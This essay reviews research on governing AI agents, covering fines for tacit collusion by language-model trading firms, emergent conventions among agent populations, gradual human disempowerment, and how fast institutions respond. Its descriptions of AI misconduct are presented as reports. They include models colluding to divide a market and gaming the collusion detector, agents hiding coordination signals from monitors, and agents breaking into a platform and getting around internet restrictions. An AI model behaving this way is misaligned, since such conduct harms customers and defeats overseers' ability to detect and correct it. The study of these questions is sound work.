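Courts are slow compared with agents that trade every few seconds. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) therefore propose sanctions that run alongside the agents. A public file sets out a graph of the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the evidence that moves it from one to another. The file also states what each penalty costs and how an agent can regain good standing. One program looks for violations in public data, and another applies the listed penalties and logs each one.

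The scheme relies on the penalty alone to make a violation unprofitable, because Pierucci and colleagues assume that AI systems may have nothing like the conscience or concern for reputation that keeps many people honest. The chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, must at least equal the gain.

In a companion paper, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated market with two firms and two products. Each firm was a language model that set its output of each product in every round, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could not talk to each other, but they had access to past prices, quantities and profits. They could collude without any agreement if each firm left a different product to the other.

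The replicated study's settings show why dividing the market is tempting. Two firms can each make the same two products, and the price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity of it sold. One firm makes the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm has the reverse costs. If they compete, each product sells for about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the product it can make for 40, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800, a gain of 356. The lowest fine in the experiment was 35% of a round's profit, or 630 here, so it deters collusion if the detector catches at least 57% of cases.

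The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in mixed pairs. In the first regime, the firms had no rules about collusion. In the second, their instructions banned it, and in the third, they faced the public graph with its warnings and fines. The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product.

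| | No rules | Written ban | Public graph with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade of collusion | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect. It reduced collusion by Grok-4 Fast, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. The graph reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. It relied on frequent enforcement, with 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine of the 90 runs had none.

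These results are good evidence against relying on a written prohibition, but they probably overstate how well the graph would protect customers. The detector relied on the same features of the market that the researchers used to grade collusion, so firms could improve their grade by avoiding whatever triggered it. For instance, a firm could meet one condition for lighter treatment while supplying up to 77% of a product, although its share under competition would be 64% in the example above. Total profits fell by 16%, but fines accounted for some of that drop. The price customers paid would have been a more independent test.

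The firms also received a notice every round about their standing and how to improve it, which they did not get under the written ban. Part of the effect may therefore come from clearer and more frequent information. The experiment also excluded a problem that defeats sanctions elsewhere, because neither firm could leave the market and return under a new name.

The approach has a clear advantage when society is changing, because an institution can amend a public file and bind every agent in the market from the next round, without waiting for developers to retrain their models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave it to later work to determine how to make such amendments safely.

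### Conventions that nobody chose

Larger populations of agents can also arrive at a shared practice without anyone telling them to, as the two simulated firms did. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and did not know it belonged to a larger group, yet whole groups settled on a single name.

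Some names won more often than others, even when an agent with no memory of earlier rounds showed no preference between them. Suppose, as an invented example of how this can happen, that agents start out equally likely to say A or B. After a mismatch, those who said B switch half the time, while those who said A switch 40% of the time. In 100 mismatches, 50 agents move to A and 40 move to B, so A becomes more common even though no agent favoured it at first. A developer who tested fresh agents one at a time would find no bias.

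Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different name. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the group dropped its convention and adopted that name. A firm or government that ran a large enough minority of the agents in a market might be able to change the market's customs in the same way, without having to persuade any people.

Agents do not seem to absorb each other's values so easily. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave about 1,200 simulated people the backgrounds and values of real respondents to the World Values Survey. The simulated people then held about 4,000 conversations on subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. Only 2 to 7% drifted far from their starting values after repeated conversations. But more than half did not express their assigned values even at the start, and the simulated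 population as a whole did not match the survey.

The two experiments are compatible, because the naming game rewarded agents for matching and the conversations did not. Together they suggest two ways a population of agents can come to share a bias. Agents may converge on a practice because they are rewarded for coordinating, or they may start out alike because they run on the same model. A developer can look for the second kind of bias in advance by testing the model, but the first appears only when many agents interact.

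Most such conventions would be harmless, and some would be useful. Purchasing agents might all start sending orders in the same format. They might also all start accepting one laboratory's certificate as sufficient proof of origin, only because agents that accepted it closed more deals. No firm would have chosen that standard, and no owner could fairly be blamed for it. An agent that learned the norms of the trade by watching others would then mistake the other agents' habit for the judgement of the people those agents serve. The practice could persist long after those people stopped trusting the laboratory. Automated systems can also settle into conflict. Yasseri and colleagues mention bots on Wikipedia that kept up disputes with one another over long periods.

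The public graph can address some of this because it responds to patterns in the market, without proof that anyone intended them. But it may also penalise innocent firms, because a firm that makes mostly oak because it is good at making oak looks rather like one that has silently agreed to leave ash to its rival.

Any such institution depends on seeing what agents do, and some coordination is hard to see. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research on how agents can hide information in harmless-looking messages, and add that prices, quantities and timing can also carry signals. Suppose several hundred purchasing agents agreed in this way to favour one mill. Each might have a registered owner with a lot to lose, which would meet two of the conditions for a sanction. But a monitor that read only the plain meaning of their messages would have no record of the coordination.

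## Whether institutions still serve people they need less

Courts, registries and fines can keep AI agents answerable to people only while the institutions that run these controls act on people's behalf. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions may slowly stop doing so, even if no AI system ever rebels or deceives its owner. Firms, ministries and media companies would hand work to AI one task at a time, usually for sensible reasons, and people would lose influence as these institutions needed them less.

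The argument has five steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and participation.
2. AI becomes a competitive substitute for people in most of these roles.
3. Competition punishes those who keep people in the roles anyway.
4. Votes and consumer choice become weaker once institutions no longer depend on people in other ways.
5. Losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another until people cannot reverse them.

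Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose control of the systems it depends on. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours adds in its guide *Gradual disempowerment* that, in the extreme case, humans might die out, but the organisation is very uncertain how likely any of this is.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

People control institutions openly through votes and purchases. Kulveit and colleagues describe a second source of control, implicit alignment, in which economies, states and cultures tend to serve people because they need people in order to function. Suppose a government collects 100 in tax, 60 of it from wages, and half the workforce strikes for a year over a demand that would cost 10 to meet. Refusing costs the government 30 in lost tax. If AI later does most of the work and wages bring in only 10, the same strike costs 5, and the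 government saves money by refusing. People still have the same legal rights and can still vote the government out, but it has lost a financial reason to meet their demands.

Some critics think this concern assumes that present institutions serve people better than they do. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002. It found that average citizens had almost no independent influence on the outcome after controlling for what affluent people and organised interests wanted. If that is right, being needed has not given American workers much influence over policy. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reanalysed the same data and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine questions in ten. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%.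 These results make the government look more responsive to middle-income people, but they don't show whose wishes it followed when the two groups agreed.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that institutions would treat people worse if they needed them less. It doesn't require institutions to be fair or even good today. As 80,000 Hours points out, people have on the whole become richer, longer-lived and more numerous, even though societies have fought wars and polluted their surroundings. If institutions already served people badly, the argument could even be stronger, since institutions that fail to correct known problems are unlikely to correct a new one.

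States support many people who do not work, which is harder to square with the first step. The members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, spend about 8% of national income on public pensions. They may do so because pensioners vote and paid taxes for decades, and because today's workers defend pensions they expect to draw. Support for children also fits the pattern because they will work later. But many states also support people with severe lifelong disabilities, whose labour they never expected, so compassion and equal rights must count for something on their own. Still, the people who receive all this support are a minority, and a working majority pays for it. It's hard to know whether the same commitments would survive if nearly everyone relied on them.

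### What oil states show

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already live largely on income that does not come from their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that a government funded by taxes on AI would resemble them and lose its incentive to look after its people. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries whose governments pay for generous subsidies and public jobs. But their citizens cannot vote their rulers out, so these two countries illustrate a different danger, that a state may provide for people without answering to them.

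Researchers have long disputed whether oil causes this. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil and minerals were less democratic, even after accounting for income and other differences. He suggested that oil money pays for security forces and also lets rulers keep taxes low, which weakens people's demand for a say in how the government spends money.

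Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparing oil countries with others may miss other differences between them. They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that countries generally did not become less democratic as they relied more on resources. Some of their estimates suggested the opposite. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the harm began only in the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries. Before then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, so rulers had less of it to spend on staying in power.

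Studies within one country avoid some of these difficulties because every town has the same national laws. In Brazil, federal grants to towns jump at fixed population thresholds. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013) compared towns above and below these thresholds and found that larger grants led to more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor. Luis Martínez (2023) found that public services in Colombian towns improved more when a town's own tax revenue rose than when its oil royalties did.

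Taken together, the studies suggest that money raised without taxing citizens weakens accountability where rulers control it and few other checks exist. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil, and has remained one. This is somewhat reassuring, because many of the countries where AI profits will arise are also democracies, while the evidence from oil is mostly about dictatorships that never became democracies.

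In another respect the comparison may be too mild, because an oil state still needs people as soldiers, police officers and clerks, and they can refuse orders. A state that had replaced them with AI would not face that constraint, and no country has ever been in that position. Unlike oil revenue in these states, AI profits go first to private companies, so much depends on whether governments tax them and who decides how to spend the proceeds.

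### How far AI has replaced people

Evidence from 2026 shows that AI use is growing and that, in some jobs, there is less work for young people. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that, by the Census Bureau's count, the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, which would be surprising if agents were already replacing costly staff on a large scale.

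Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, three economists who track US employment, updated their results the same month. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The economists did not find widespread displacement in the workforce as a whole. The gap matters because firms that stop hiring beginners will later have fewer experienced people. Other causes, such as earlier over-hiring in the software industry, may explain part of it.

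Figures on governments' use of AI are older and cruder. The US Government Accountability Office counted 1,110 uses of AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. This count weights a tool that sorts mail the same as one that helps decide who receives a benefit.

None of these figures measures influence. A firm can use AI heavily and still need its staff, and a young programmer without a job has the same vote as before. Better evidence would show whether employers concede less to strikers in trades that use more AI, or whether governments are less responsive to regions where taxes on wages raise less revenue. The 2026 data supports the claim that substitution has begun in some places, but until someone collects this evidence, we will know little about the political effects.

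The first effects may come from people who work with AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use assistants, argues that human workers will face competition from human-AI teams before they face autonomous agents. It describes situational disempowerment, in which someone has a distorted picture of reality, makes judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their values. If teams whose human members are disempowered in this way outcompete people who work without AI, important work could drift away from human values even while a person signs off every decision and employment statistics show no job losses.

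### Does competition force the change?

80,000 Hours describes how people might hand control to AI without wanting to, because moving away from it would put them at a disadvantage. A financial firm does well with AI traders, so its rivals copy it. Politicians use AI advisers to win elections. Later, a company's board overrules its AI systems, and the share price collapses because the systems' strategy was better.

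How strong the pressure is to replace people with AI depends on profit margins and on the rules. Suppose a firm that uses an AI agent to buy timber can make a table for 92, while a firm with human buyers spends 95. If competition brings the price down to 94, the second firm loses 1 on every table and must switch to an agent or close. If the law requires a person to approve each purchase, both firms spend 95 and the price cannot stay below that for long. The rule fails if a foreign firm can sell in the same market without obeying it. Competition between states and between AI developers is harder to regulate for the same reason.

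The fullest critique of the argument, an essay called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that competition leads to the outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe. It argues that competition may explain why people stop doing the work, but not why AI systems would own the proceeds. An owner who tells her agents to make as much money as possible, and never checks on them, competes as well as anyone and still keeps the money. The essay also notes that only a few countries and companies lead in AI. If their systems are truthful and do as they are told, the few dozen people in charge have strong reason to prevent their own loss of power and could probably agree on how. The essay therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few people's hands. Its guess is that a future in which developers solve the technical problem of alignment but everyone still loses power is about ten times less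 likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Defenders of the argument reply that the people at the top have less freedom than the objection assumes. A chief executive who ignores profit loses her job, and a prime minister spends much of his time serving the needs of the state he nominally directs. Leaders also find it hard to agree when each side wants a larger share of the gains. Some may accept a bargain that keeps them rich for life and leaves the consequences to whoever comes after them.

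These replies show that humans could conceivably lose all power, but not that they are likely to. For most people, though, the dispute matters less than it seems to. The timber manager would have no more say in a country run by a dozen owners of AI companies than in one run by the AI systems themselves, because institutions would have stopped responding to her in both. The essay accepts that gradual economic and political change could put the owners in charge without a coup.

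### What votes and purchases can still do

People will not lose their legal powers merely because AI does their jobs. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company through which AI systems could act and be held responsible for harm. It considers the objection that this would speed up human disempowerment, and argues in response that people will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

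*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar case for the economy. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and pass the money on to people. Consumers would then still decide what sells. This includes culture, where AI might make every film and song but people would choose which to watch and hear.

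The argument is right that human income need not vanish, but ownership is very uneven. In the United States, the richest tenth of households hold close to nine-tenths of all shares. Ordinary investors also cannot buy into many of the fastest-growing companies until they are listed on a stock exchange, when much of the growth may be over. People who own little would depend on the state to tax the owners and share the proceeds, just when, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, it has less reason to listen to them. Unlike a worker who loses her savings, someone who lives entirely on a public payment has no other income to fall back on if the government cuts it.

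Consumer choice has a different weakness, because culture shapes what consumers want. In the persuasion experiments, AI systems moved opinions further than skilled humans did, though most of the effect faded within months. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will notice which of their neighbours are thriving and copy them, so that addictive or harmful content loses ground. This could work for harms that show quickly, such as compulsive phone use, but when a whole society's idea of what is normal changes slowly, people have no thriving neighbours to compare themselves with.

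British tax officials still collect revenue in the name of the King, but he has only formal power and no say in how the government spends it. One defender of the argument suggests that voters could end up in the same position. A critic answers that kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, James II fled, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered this. On this view, people would notice an attempt to sideline them and fight it. But Parliament won by raising an army of people willing to fight. If machines did most of the policing and soldiering, a majority could be just as angry and have far less force to threaten with.

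### What loyal assistants could change

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* relies heavily on the possibility that people who are losing influence could ask a truthful AI assistant what is happening and what to do about it. Assistants could warn their users, represent their political interests and help large numbers of people bargain with one another. The essay also denies that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. If the systems were wiser than people and did what people wanted, delegating to them could give people more control over events, just as a patient gains by letting a surgeon operate.

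Warnings do not always lead to action. Scientists have described the dangers of climate change in detail for decades, yet governments have done less than their own targets require. People may also choose assistants that spare them bad news. The essay imagines a future in which each assistant gives its user what she asks for, but most users prefer assistants that play down long-term risks and regard people who want blunter ones as cranks.

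An assistant's loyalty to its user may also have limits. A defender of the argument imagines an assistant that tells its user her country needs radical reform but declines to advise her on it, because officials oversee its conduct and might regard the advice as subversive. The same problem exists inside government. If a ministry's AI systems follow the ministry's rules and interests, the minister may end up approving decisions she cannot really change. If they instead follow the president personally, a republic moves towards one-man rule. The critics' best answer is that ministers would foresee this and adjust the systems' goals, or that a state's official goals include protecting its people. Either might work in a country with strong courts and a free press, institutions that now depend on human staff themselves.

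Even if AI assistants were perfectly loyal, there would remain a problem that no assistant can solve for one person. Suppose ten furniture firms can each save 3 units a year by letting AI do the work of their trainee joiners. Each firm that does so costs every firm, itself included, 1 unit a year, because the region slowly loses people skilled enough to notice when the systems make mistakes. Whatever the others do, a firm that drops its trainees saves 3 and loses 1 as a result, so it comes out 2 ahead. If all ten do it, each saves 3, loses 10 and ends up 7 worse off. No owner wanted this result, even though every owner's assistant obeyed instructions and gave truthful advice.

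The same pattern can appear wherever each AI system serves one operator and the harm falls on many people. Making the systems more responsive would only make each firm act on its own interest sooner. The ten owners need an enforceable agreement, and assistants could help by drafting terms, checking compliance and finding a split that all ten accept. Cooperation is easier because the firms deal with one another year after year. But an agreement among the owners would protect the trainees only as far as the owners need them. For protection beyond that, the trainees would need a union, a law or some other institution in which they had a say. The proposal for full-stack alignment, which would have institutions as well as AI systems follow what people value, is meant to address this gap.

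### Do the losses reinforce one another?

Kulveit and colleagues think that when people lose power in one part of society, this leads to losses elsewhere. Companies that no longer need workers have money to spend on lobbying, new laws favour them further, and people surrounded by AI-made content come to see this as natural. Those who might have resisted in one domain find that they have lost influence in the others.

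The loss is not necessarily irreversible just because the domains affect each other. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence on an invented scale, and each lost point leads to the loss of another half a point through its effects on politics and culture. The total loss is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ..., or 20 points. If each lost point instead leads to the loss of another nine-tenths of a point, the total is 100. The loss grows without limit only if each lost point causes the loss of at least one more. Nobody has estimated how much further loss each point causes, and the amount could differ between countries.

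Links between the economy, the state and culture can also help keep each of them serving people. One critic asked why they would not correct one another, given that all three start out serving people reasonably well. An electorate that still controls the state can tax companies, and a critical press can alert the electorate. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires the first few losses of human influence to be large enough to overcome these corrections, so it depends heavily on how quickly and how evenly AI replaces people.

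*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a broader objection from sociology, that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse, as if a society could slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People act on what they believe is happening or about to happen. Depositors who expect a sound bank to fail, for example, can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect to lose their place might strike, vote for bans or turn on AI companies long before AI systems could replace them. Jedlička calls such a rupture a social singularity, and argues that the most serious disruptions may come from people's expectations of advanced AI as well as from the technology itself.

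This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would happen smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep their influence. Protest can fail or target the wrong thing, and a frightened government might buy more AI surveillance to contain it. Jedlička presents conflict as a source of other possible futures, some of them sudden and violent, and does not promise that people would win.

### AI as one more social technology

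Societies have absorbed powerful impersonal systems before. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models to markets, bureaucracies and print. A market price reduces millions of facts about supply and demand to one number that a buyer can act on, and a language model similarly condenses what huge numbers of people have written. On this view, groups of people are competing over who gains from the new technology, and it is a mistake to think of the models as agents that compete with people.

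According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the great rupture began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution, when markets and bureaucracies displaced older and more intimate ways of living. These systems had no intentions and often operated without regard for the individuals caught up in them. People have therefore long lived with institutions that drift from what they want, so what is now called gradual disempowerment may not be new.

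Farrell and his co-authors wrote in March 2025 that existing systems were very far from being able to act on a changing world and revise their goals. That part of their view has aged, since large companies now run agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their historical point does not depend on it. Libel law and peer review tempered the effects of print, and deposit insurance and financial regulators did the same for markets. They stress that people won these safeguards through long, organised effort and had to keep revising them.

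But those people had power because they were needed. Factory workers could stop the factories, and governments that wanted soldiers and taxes had to make concessions to those who supplied them. Markets and bureaucracies also ran on human labour, so even the people they treated badly could slow them down. If AI takes over that labour, people would lose the leverage that let them tame earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues may exaggerate how much of people's influence rests on being needed, and the oil studies suggest that established democracies can survive when they depend somewhat less on their citizens. But the history of reform gives little reason to expect that it would succeed in a society where hardly anyone's refusal to work would matter.

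*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recommends leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until later, because a slow problem gives people time to study it and better AI to help them. Waiting makes sense for research, which will be easier once there is more to observe. It is riskier for changes to taxes, ownership and legal rights, because people who wait until employers and governments can manage without them will no longer have the leverage to bargain for those changes.

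## Whether institutions can speed up or AI development slow down

People who want new rules on taxes, ownership or AI agents need institutions that act while those people still have leverage. A society that lags behind events can adapt faster or slow the events down. In the equations for a user without an assistant, the lag was the speed of change divided by the speed of learning, so halving the speed of change helps as much as doubling the speed of learning. In politics, though, speeding up institutions and slowing down AI development are very different tasks.

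### How fast policy follows opinion

The American states offer a long record of how quickly policy follows opinion. *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (Caughey and Warshaw, 2017) compares state policy with public opinion from 1936 to 2014, using about 1.5 million people's answers to poll questions on more than 300 issues, according to MIT News' *People power*. Where the public was more liberal, policy later moved in a liberal direction, especially on social questions such as abortion and gay rights.

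But policy moved slowly, and large shifts built up from small steps over many years. For example, if a state each year closed a tenth of the gap between its policies and what its voters want, it would need nearly seven years to close half the gap and 22 to close nine-tenths of it. If opinion kept moving steadily in one direction, policy would stay about ten years behind.

States have become more responsive to public opinion since the early 1970s. Much of this responsiveness came from sitting politicians adjusting to opinion, and changes in party control explain only a fraction of it. That helps with speed, because policy can change without waiting for an election. The findings are less useful to reformers, because Caughey and Warshaw found no sign that direct democracy or campaign finance rules made states more responsive. Even the voting-rights reforms of the 1960s did not clearly change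 how closely policy in the South followed opinion, a result they call puzzling.

In Washington, policy changes with overwhelming support often fail to happen within four years, the period Gilens and Page allowed in their study of average citizens' influence. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) used their data and found that changes favoured by at least 80% of middle-income Americans happened 47% of the time, compared with 52% for changes favoured by at least 80% of affluent Americans. So the system is slow for the rich too. Blocking a policy seems easier than passing one. An early draft of *When do the rich win* found that the poor did slightly worse than other groups, mostly because middle-income and rich Americans could stop policies from passing.

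Researchers also disagree about whose opinions policy follows. Gilens and Page put the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups into one statistical model, and estimated a weight of 0.76 for the affluent and 0.03 for average citizens. Bashir objects that the method cannot reliably separate average from affluent citizens because their preferences are so similar, with a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after correcting for survey error. He generated artificial data in which average citizens had just over half the influence of the affluent, and in more than a fifth of trials the method still estimated average citizens' influence as practically zero. Gilens replied in 2016 that the simulation was flawed.

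The political scientist Peter Enns raised another objection in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*. He argued that the policies most popular with middle-income people are usually also the most popular with the rich, even when one group likes them more than the other. As a result, he wrote, policy ends up about where it would be if politicians followed middle-income people and ignored the rich. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), Enns argued that many studies had gone wrong by looking only at questions on which income groups differ. He thinks this produced a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in a whole set of data disappears or reverses in parts of it.

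Gilens answers in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that getting the policy one wants differs from having influence over it. Enns accepts that representation by coincidence can be worrying. The distinction probably matters more for the future than it did for the period they studied, because AI could make the interests of rich and middle-income people diverge, for instance over taxes on firms that have replaced their workers. A government that had only ever followed the rich would then stop serving middle-income people, even though its behaviour had not changed.

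### A law's timetable and a model's

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a major law can take. It bans a few uses of AI and places duties on others, with the heaviest on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties on high-risk uses.

| Step | Date | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
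| European Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Bans begin to apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties on general-purpose models begin to apply | August 2025 | 51 |
| Main high-risk duties, original date | August 2026 | 63 |
| Main high-risk duties, new date | December 2027 | 79 |
| High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products, new date | August 2028 | 87 |

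METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are about four months. The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems will start 16 months later than planned. Over that delay, task length would grow about fivefold if it doubled every seven months, 16-fold if it doubled every four months, and about 44-fold if it doubled every 89 days.

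These numbers measure different things. METR's tasks come mostly from software work, and hiring and credit do not change in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, a level the best models had reached by spring 2026, so nobody can be sure the trend has continued. The wide range of doubling times is another reason to be cautious about projecting far ahead.

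In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define the gap as AI capability minus society's capacity to control it. They acknowledge that neither has an agreed measure, so nobody can calculate the gap. A growing gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because safeguards may have had a margin to spare, and a constant gap may already be dangerous.

The legislators were also more active than the timetable suggests. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and legislators added them during the negotiations. Many firms also prepare for a duty before it takes effect. The postponement took only about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025. The EU can evidently amend a law fairly quickly, though here it did so to give firms more time, partly because the technical standards they needed were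 late.

### Ways to make institutions faster

A legislature can set the aims of a law and let a standing regulator fill in the details. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the US aviation regulator grounded 171 aircraft the next day. It could act that quickly because it already had the legal power, the engineers and a register of every aircraft. A timber regulator with similar powers could suspend a disgraced sawmill within days, without waiting for a new statute. The EU's AI Act goes some way towards this by letting the European Commission add to the list of high-risk uses, or change the amount of computing that brings a model under stricter rules, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

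Governments can also act on AI within hours. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most capable models. Within hours, the company had disabled both models for every customer. That is faster than any doubling time, but although the order was aimed at foreigners, American customers also lost access for nearly three weeks.

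Such powers also reduce legitimacy, since they move decisions from elected legislators to officials. American courts have become less willing to accept this shift. Since 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a regulator that stretches an old law to cover AI may lose in court a few years later.

Expiry dates are meant to stop rules from outlasting their purpose. Congress gave several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date of 2005, then kept renewing them until some lapsed in March 2020. An expiry date can force a vote, but legislators can still renew a rule without reconsidering it.

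Other rules adjust without a vote. Congress had to approve each increase in US Social Security pensions until 1975, when they began to rise automatically with prices. But an automatic rule repeats any error in its formula until someone corrects it. The first Social Security formula counted inflation twice for future retirees, and Congress had to fix it in 1977. An automatic rule also needs a measure that keeps working. A law that tightened safety duties each time METR's task length doubled would have been hard to apply in 2026, when the best models reached the limit of what the tests could measure.

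AI might speed up lawmaking. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written, and its sponsor revealed this to his colleagues only afterwards. The United Arab Emirates said in 2025 that it expected AI to make lawmaking 70% faster. A gain that large seems unlikely in a democracy where bargaining takes up most of the time. The EU's AI Act entered into force 39 months after the Commission published a complete draft, so even instant drafting would not have shortened that period much.

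AI is more promising for reading the public's replies to consultations. The British government reported in May 2025 that an AI tool called Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into nearly the same themes as officials had. AI mediation can also help a few hundred people produce a joint statement in weeks. But AI also makes it easier to swamp a consultation with fake responses. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 US proposal about internet regulation were fake, even though modern language models weren't yet available to write them.

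Automated decisions about individuals are the riskiest use, because one error can reach everybody at once. Australia's automated Robodebt scheme spread people's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. If their benefits did not fit the result, the welfare agency claimed they had been overpaid. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people before it abandoned the method. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, and a language model might make subtler mistakes that officials would find harder to spot.

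Weyl and his co-authors give an economic reason to expect such trouble, citing Catalini, Hui and Wu, who argue that once text and code cost almost nothing to produce, the scarce resource is people's capacity to check them. A ministry that drafts ten times as many rules with the same number of lawyers has only moved the delay from drafting to legal review.

Their historical cases suggest that institutions act quickly in a crisis when they have built the means to do so beforehand. In 2014, protesters in Taiwan occupied the legislature for three weeks over a trade deal with China, and civic programmers helped calm the crisis. The government adopted the tools and habits the programmers developed, which helped people find masks on live online maps during the COVID pandemic. India's biometric identity system reached more than 1.3 billion people and gave hundreds of millions access to banking, but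 its identity checks failed for some of the poorest, who lost food rations and pensions as a result.

Speed may therefore be most useful for measures that are temporary and easy to reverse. For example, a regulator could suspend a model immediately, but the suspension would end after 90 days unless the legislature confirmed it. This gives the legislature time to catch a mistake. Suspending benefits this way works badly, because even a few weeks without food rations can do lasting harm.

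### Attempts to slow AI down

Some AI developers now say that institutions need more time. In a June 2026 essay that Weyl and colleagues discuss, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI was improving exponentially while policy moved at its usual pace. A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate worldwide.

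Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to do the same, and that Elon Musk, who controls xAI, endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, though his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

The second step is harder because competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law, so developers probably cannot coordinate their pace without some form of government approval. The leading companies could also use a voluntary agreement as a pretext for keeping newer rivals out.

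Companies have already paused some work on their own. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training and running its most capable models with tools. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

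The companies gave something up by making these decisions, so the decisions are better evidence than essays. But each company was responding to problems with its own systems, and none had promised to wait for legislators. A two-week pause gives institutions at most two more weeks, which is little time compared with the 39 months a law needs. Anthropic had also weakened its earlier promise in February. Semafor reported that the company would no longer commit to pausing if its safeguards were inadequate but it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

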